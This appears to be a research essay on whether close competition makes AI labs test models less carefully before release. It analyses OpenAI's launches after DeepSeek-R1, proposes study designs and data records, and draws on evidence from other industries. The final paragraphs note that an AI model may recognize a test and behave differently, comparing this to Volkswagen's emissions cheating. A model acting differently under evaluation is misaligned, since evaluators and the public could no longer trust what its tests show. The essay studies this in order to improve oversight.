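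Adding control variables could account for how dangerous a model is and how large a step in capability it represents, but some of these variables depend on the lab's own decisions. A lab under pressure may test less, find fewer dangers and give its model a lower risk rating. Controlling for that rating would then make the short testing look justified. The step in capability is safer to control for because outsiders can estimate it from benchmark scores.

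The 11 releases with published access windows are far too few for this regression. They come from two labs and fall in nine quarters, so the regression has to estimate nine quarterly effects, one difference between the labs, and β. With 11 unknowns and 11 observations, it fits perfectly and leaves no way to estimate its error. Only the two quarters in which both labs have a release provide information about β. The estimate of β is −8.4 days per point using the gap on the day before launch, which looks like a strong race effect, but +6.4 using the new model's gap.

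### Designs that could separate the causes

Comparing releases within one lab controls for lasting differences between labs without a large regression. The comparison works best when the evaluator and the size of the step are also the same, but the lab's gap to its rivals must differ. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Epoch AI's spring scores, Anthropic was 5.2 points behind its best rival before the first launch and 5.3 behind before the second. The two releases are well matched, but they provide almost no evidence about closeness because the gap barely changed.

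A rival's surprise release changes the gap at a time the lab did not choose. For launches the lab had already scheduled, researchers can compare the planned dates and tests with what the lab did after the surprise. This largely avoids reverse causation. It also reduces the influence of danger and step size, because the lab had designed its next model before the surprise. The method requires a real surprise and a record of the earlier plan. It also assumes that the rival's release affects caution only by making the race closer, which is often doubtful.

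A rule change that applies to only some labs can help separate the rule's effect from other causes. Suppose that a new law applies only to large labs, and their average documentation lag falls from 20 days to 2, while the lag at exempt labs falls from 20 to 14. The exempt labs improved by six days without the law, so the large labs probably would have too, and the law accounts for the other 12 days of their improvement. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That assumption is uncertain if the exempt labs are small companies far from the frontier.

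GovAI's comparison of the same model in the United States and Europe uses a related idea. The lab, the model's danger and the step size are the same in both places, so the remaining explanations are mostly differences between the places.

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to watch how rivals respond when a rule slows one lab. They nearly had such a case in June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, was off the market for 19 days. If close competition shortens testing, other labs could have taken more time during that period. But OpenAI came under restrictions of its own in those days, and any lab that expected Fable 5 to return soon had little reason to change its plans.

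Placebo outcomes can check all these designs. Political scientists and economists use placebo tests to look for an association that should be absent if a design's assumptions hold, according to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*. Epidemiologists call a placebo outcome a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* sets two main conditions for a good one: the suspected cause must not affect it, and the hidden confounders that affect the outcome under study must affect it too. Researchers should also state in advance which bias they expect and in what direction.

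Many obvious candidates fail the first condition. For example, the number of languages in a model's multilingual tests has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a lab in a hurry might cut those tests too.

The time METR takes to evaluate models without help from their developers is a better candidate. Automation and METR's staffing affect it, but a lab's launch plans do not. METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 48 days after the model's release, and its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 44 days after that model's release. If this interval also shrank over many models as the leading labs drew closer, researchers should suspect that evaluators had become faster rather than that labs had become less careful. The measure is still imperfect, because METR may hurry when a model attracts a lot of public attention.

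A study design can be flawed even if a placebo test finds nothing. *Negative controls*, another methodological paper, points out that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. This could plausibly happen here, because automation tends to look like a race effect while selective disclosure tends to hide one.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a surprise release

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with freely downloadable weights, on January 20, 2025. Before then, OpenAI's o1 led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8.5 points on Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. R1 cut OpenAI's lead to 3 points, or about two and a half months. Google updated a reasoning model the next day, but that update alone would have cut the lead only to 6.4 points.

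On January 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1, called a new competitor "invigorating" and wrote, "we will pull up some releases," The Hill reported. This is unusually direct evidence that a lab meant to launch sooner because of a rival. But Altman did not name the releases or mention testing, and executives have reasons to reassure investors and customers when a competitor is in the news.

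The table shows what OpenAI released next.

| Release | Public plan before R1 | Launch | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Around the end of January | January 31 | Same day |
| Deep research | None known | February 2 for Pro subscribers; February 25 for Plus subscribers | February 25, 23 days after the first launch |
| GPT-4.5 | None known | February 27 | Same day |
| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | April 16 | Same day |

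#### o3-mini kept its public date

In December, OpenAI said it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterward, according to Quartz. On January 17, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalized a version of o3-mini and would ship it in about "a couple of weeks", Windows Central reported. OpenAI launched o3-mini exactly two weeks later.

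However, investingLive (2025) relayed a Wired report that o3-mini would come out "ahead of its originally planned schedule". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had internally planned to release the model a few days later. Even then, the change would be small compared with the timeline OpenAI had announced in December.

Much of the outside testing also came too early for R1 to have shortened it. OpenAI had made the near-final checkpoint available for public jailbreak attempts on January 4, 16 days before R1's release, and the finalized version existed by January 17. R1 could have affected only the last 11 days before launch. OpenAI may still have been running its final internal tests for dangerous capabilities then, but it gives no dates for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI hurried them. In the card, OpenAI rated o3-mini a medium risk overall and reported that it was the first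 model to reach that level for autonomy.

#### Deep research came without its card

Deep research fits a race effect better. OpenAI launched it 13 days after R1 and six days after Altman's post. A day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying it had tested the underlying model, rated it a medium risk, and would publish a system card when Plus subscribers got access. OpenAI had expected that to take about a month, but it took 23 days.

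OpenAI wrote that it used the time before the wider release for further human probing and automated tests of some risks, so it finished some of its testing only after paying customers had the product. A hurried launch could explain this, but so could a staged rollout in which the lab learns from a small group first. Another reason OpenAI gave for starting small was that each query needed a lot of computing power.

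The danger of deep research does not explain why its card came late. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4.5 card that deep research scored 28 percent on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, while GPT-4.5 scored 18 percent. Yet OpenAI published the GPT-4.5 card on launch day. A policy of waiting for wider access before publishing a card would explain the difference, and so would a sudden decision to launch deep research early. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing the launch date OpenAI had planned before January 20.

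#### The full o3 came later than planned

OpenAI did not move up the launch of the full o3. After R1 came out, Altman said o3 was "more than a few weeks, less than a few months" away, according to The Decoder. It launched on April 16, 75 days after o3-mini, and its system card has the same date (OpenAI, 2025). METR had more time with o3 than with o1-preview or GPT-4.5, although some other testers reportedly had only days. However, Pro subscribers could use an early version of o3 through deep research 73 days before the general launch.

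The episode is decent evidence that R1 did not reduce the outside testing of o3-mini, and weak evidence that it may have hurried the release of deep research. It is little help in estimating the size of any general race effect, because all the leading labs faced the same surprise, which leaves no unaffected lab for comparison. DeepSeek had also released V3 in December, which gave rivals some warning.

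R1 changed more than the capability gap. Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open-source AI and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI also planned to show users more of its models' reasoning, following DeepSeek's example. A study that counted openness as caution might therefore find that a close rival had made OpenAI more careful, even though OpenAI was copying a popular feature.

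### The data these designs need

Most of the missing information already exists inside labs and evaluation groups. The table lists the records that would be most useful.

| Record | What it should contain | Problem it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Dated checkpoints | When the lab finished each version, first tested it, gave it to employees and released it | Step size, reused tests and models held back from the public |
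| Testing hours | Staff hours, computing power and number of trials for each kind of test | Automation |
| Access logs | Each evaluator's first and last day, outages, usage limits and depth of access | Windows that labs measure differently |
| Refused requests | Requests for earlier, longer or deeper access, with the lab's answer and reason | Selective disclosure |
| Launch plans | Each target date, when the lab changed it and why | Surprise releases and government requests |

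A good record of an evaluator's access to a model can be short. SecureBio reports that it tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off. If every evaluator published this much detail for every release, researchers could at least compare testing periods of the same kind. SecureBio's record would be more useful if it also included the number of staff hours and any requests that OpenAI turned down.

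Refused requests, which include more than requests for extra days, are the hardest of these records to get because neither side has much reason to publish them. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluators' test data. Companies have also shared fixed examples of a model's reasoning instead of continuous access to it. If an evaluator accepts such terms, the record may show a three-week window but not what the evaluator asked for. Evaluators' own refusals, such as Apollo's for Claude Opus 4.6, belong in the same log.

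Embedded evaluators could examine these records inside the labs without publishing them all. They could check when testing began, or whether a launch date moved after a rival's announcement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the approach as still underdeveloped, and most outside evaluations have not included live internal systems. A study of competition would also need the same records from several labs, including records of uneventful releases, because records collected only after an incident would overrepresent the launches that went wrong.

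## What studies of competition and care in other fields found

Eleven AI releases are too few to show whether labs take less care when rivals are close. Economists have studied similar questions about scientists, vehicle inspectors, credit rating agencies and hospitals, with far more data and better measures of quality. Where competition was stronger, they found lower standards in the first three fields but higher standards in hospitals.

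### Scientists racing to publish protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, they found that second-place projects are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21 percent fewer citations.

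In one model of scientific races, a scientist who works longer produces a better structure but is more likely to lose the race. Suppose that another month would raise quality by 3 percent but cut the chance of finishing first from 50 to 40 percent. If second place earns half as much credit as first, the expected share of credit falls from 0.75 to 0.70. That is a drop of about 7 percent, more than the gain in quality, so the scientist should publish now. If second place earns 80 percent as much, the expected share falls by only 2 percent, and the extra month is worthwhile. Scientists in the model cannot see each other's progress. They hurry more when a rival is more likely to exist and when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

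Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each scientist expected, so they predicted which proteins would attract it from facts available before a project began, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical method to select the most useful of more than 4,000 such variables and predict how heavily other scientists would cite each protein's structure. The predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but they identified the contested proteins.

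The sample contains 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, including how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the proposed structure fits those data. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th, leaving out the comparison group described below. The more promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6 percent. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

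Controlling for proteins' size and complexity, since promising proteins might be harder to solve, reduced the estimated drop in quality by only about 10 percent. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein compared other labs with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover a wide variety of proteins. The genomics groups had less reason to race because they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent at other labs. If difficulty explained the whole drop in quality, the drop should have been the same in both groups, but it was about 0.26 standard deviations in the genomics groups and 0.65 in the other labs. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition, and consider it a conservative estimate because the genomics groups may have raced a little too.

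The comparison also shows why speed alone is a poor measure of care. Genomics groups took an average of 0.6 years from X-ray experiment to depositing the structure, compared with 1.7 years for other labs, yet the genomics structures were of slightly higher quality. Those structures were simpler, and the genomics groups seldom spent time writing a paper.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists how they would handle an imaginary project. Those who read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. But the first group planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. If AI labs respond in the same way, counting days of testing would exaggerate how much less careful they become. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers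 found broadly similar responses in most of the other fields it covered.

Hill and Stein used whether a protein came from humans to predict how much competition there would be to work out its structure. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and that much added competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because they attract more competition. Simply comparing structures that ended up in a race with the rest would have missed the effect on quality, because the two groups hardly differed. Whether a race happened is a noisy measure of how much competition a scientist expected, and the public capability gap may be just as noisy a measure of the competition that AI labs expect.

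Like these scientists, AI labs gain from being first and do not know how far their rivals' secret work has progressed. But no archive has scores for how carefully labs tested their models. The consequences of haste also differ. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI lab can also fix a model after launch, but it cannot undo harm the model has already done.

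The survey experiment would be the easiest to copy. Researchers could describe the same hypothetical model to AI lab employees, randomly vary how close the nearest rival is, and ask which tests they would run before launch. The answers would measure intentions rather than behavior, and employees might answer in ways that make them look responsible. A comparison group would be harder to find, because all the leading labs sell their models. The nearest equivalent may be models that a lab builds only for internal use, although competition also gives the lab a reason to start using those quickly.

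### Vehicle inspectors who pass cars that should fail

In New York State, private businesses test vehicles' emissions for a fee set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations cannot compete on this fee, but they can try to keep customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed them, and a returning customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repair work.

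Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles. After they controlled for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood, each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.089 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival led a station to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. Over the four years, this came to at least 39,000 extra passes.

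Stations in crowded areas might differ in other ways, so the study made two further comparisons. The first looked at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so cannot lose customers to a neighbor. Their pass rates did not rise when more stations were nearby. The second compared older and newer cars, because the rules made cheating easier on older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones.

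New stations responded most strongly to competition. Each rival was associated with a rise of about 0.29 points in their pass rate, compared with 0.07 for established stations. Most new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. If AI follows the same pattern, a lab trying to enter the market would release models less carefully than an established one facing the same rivals. Bennett and colleagues warn that even with these checks, their results cannot definitively establish cause, because the number of nearby rivals is not random.

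When a car wrongly passes an emissions inspection, the harm falls mostly on other people, who breathe the polluted air. AI has a similar problem when customers want a model that refuses fewer requests and someone else suffers from its misuse. But AI customers also want a capable and reliable product, while a driver wants little from an inspection except a pass. AI labs can also compete on price.

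As the rule for older cars suggests, AI researchers could compare precautions that a lab can easily cut with precautions that a rule protects. California's SB 53 requires a safety report by launch day but sets no minimum testing time. If close rivals make labs less careful, they should affect testing time more than the date of the report.

### Credit ratings that the rated companies pay for

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors want accurate grades, but the companies being graded usually pay for them and prefer high ones. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

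Fitch's share of ratings grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of the study period, 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in the group that includes airlines and pipelines. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to measure how the two older agencies responded, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry at once.

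The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share, or 14 percentage points, was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances.

The grades also became less informative. Companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before, which suggests that defaults had not become harder to predict in those industries. AI researchers could use a similar check, such as the time METR takes to evaluate models without their developers' help.

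Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the reward credit rating agencies got for a good reputation. An agency that expects high profits for years has a lot to lose from inaccurate ratings, and a new rival reduces those future profits. Feedback is also slow, because many bonds fall due 10 or 20 years after agencies first rate them. Similarly, an AI lab may neglect a rare catastrophic risk for a long time before anyone notices.

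Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's market share in each industry from its position in 1995, to check whether Fitch had grown for reasons related to the ratings themselves. For AI, researchers might try to use labs' chip orders from years earlier to predict how close the labs will be. But chip supply is a confounder, so this would not isolate the effect of rivals.

The causal explanation is still open to dispute. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamined the question with the same measure but allowed for other factors that might have influenced both Fitch's share and the ratings. Research on government debt suggests that it also matters who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that the two older agencies' grades were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller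 agency, did. It also finds that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to win business with generous grades.

### English hospitals and the role of visible quality

A 2006 reform in England gave patients more choice of hospital. The National Health Service paid hospitals a fixed price for each type of treatment, so they could compete for patients by offering better care but not lower prices. In a 2013 study, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals in more and less competitive areas before and after the reform. Where patients had more alternatives, death rates after heart attacks fell more and hospital stays became shorter, without higher spending.

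Prices were also fixed for New York's vehicle emissions tests, but competition there had the opposite effect. Fixed prices push firms to compete on whatever else their customers want. Hospital patients wanted good treatment, while drivers wanted their cars to pass. The table compares these conditions with those for AI releases.

| Field | Price | What the customer wants | When mistakes become visible | Care when competition is stronger |
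|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | None; scientists compete for credit | Important results, early | Quality scores exist for each structure | Lower |
| Emissions tests | Fixed | A pass | Seldom | Lower |
| Company credit ratings | Set by the agencies | A high grade | Often years later | Lower, but the cause is disputed |
| English hospitals | Fixed | Good treatment | Often within weeks | Higher |
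| AI releases | Set by the labs | Capability, reliability, low prices and sometimes fewer refusals | Quickly for common errors; late or never for rare dangers | Not established |

Other financial research also suggests that the effect of competition depends on who pays and how soon mistakes show. Becker and Milbourn cite work that found competition among stock analysts beneficial. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and they can soon check the analysts' short-term predictions. Even in the rating business, a new competitor does not always lower standards. Another study Becker and Milbourn cite found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a market with only one established agency.

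These findings fit the prediction that close rivals would make AI labs more careful about failures customers notice and less careful about catastrophic risks. But precautions against the first may also reduce the second. Heart attack patients seldom choose their hospital, so their better survival suggests that competing for other patients raised standards more widely. Similarly, a lab that improves its monitoring to prevent data leaks might also get better at catching dangerous misuse.

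The hospital result is harder to apply to AI because labs compete on price. A lab can use money saved on testing to lower its prices, and customers notice a lower price much sooner than weaker testing.

Researchers could use the hospital design to study a reform that made AI safety easier for customers to compare, such as a standard public score for each release. They could check whether labs with close rivals improved more after the reform than labs with distant ones. But they would have only a handful of labs to compare, and a score could encourage labs to neglect whatever it didn't measure.

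### Counting rivals does not measure the gap

Most of these studies measured how many competitors a firm had or how the market was divided among them. Bennett and colleagues counted nearby stations, Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's market share, and Hill and Stein identified contested projects. None measured how far apart the leading competitors were. A market with five distant rivals would look more competitive by a simple count than one with two that are almost level.

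In New York, a testing station's first nearby rival had about three times the estimated effect of an average one. The leading AI labs already have several competitors, so they are unlike an isolated station that gains its first. The distance to those competitors is mainly what changes from one release to the next, and the station data cannot show how much that matters.

These studies show how much data it can take to detect a small effect. Even with 11,423 stations, the estimated effect of an additional rival was only about 3.4 times its standard error. With a hundredth as many, the standard error would be roughly ten times larger, and the effect would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

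A study of carmakers came nearer to measuring how close rivals were. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, the researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead of a given model. They found more cheating on emissions where competition was fierce. Volkswagen's cars could detect a laboratory test and behave differently during it, so the researchers used measurements taken outside the laboratory.

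AI evaluators face a related problem when a model recognizes a test, which can happen even if nobody designed it to do so. The count of similar cars is also worth copying because it measures competition for the same customers, which the capability gap can miss. Researchers could ask customers which AI model they would use if their current one disappeared, and use the answers alongside the gap.
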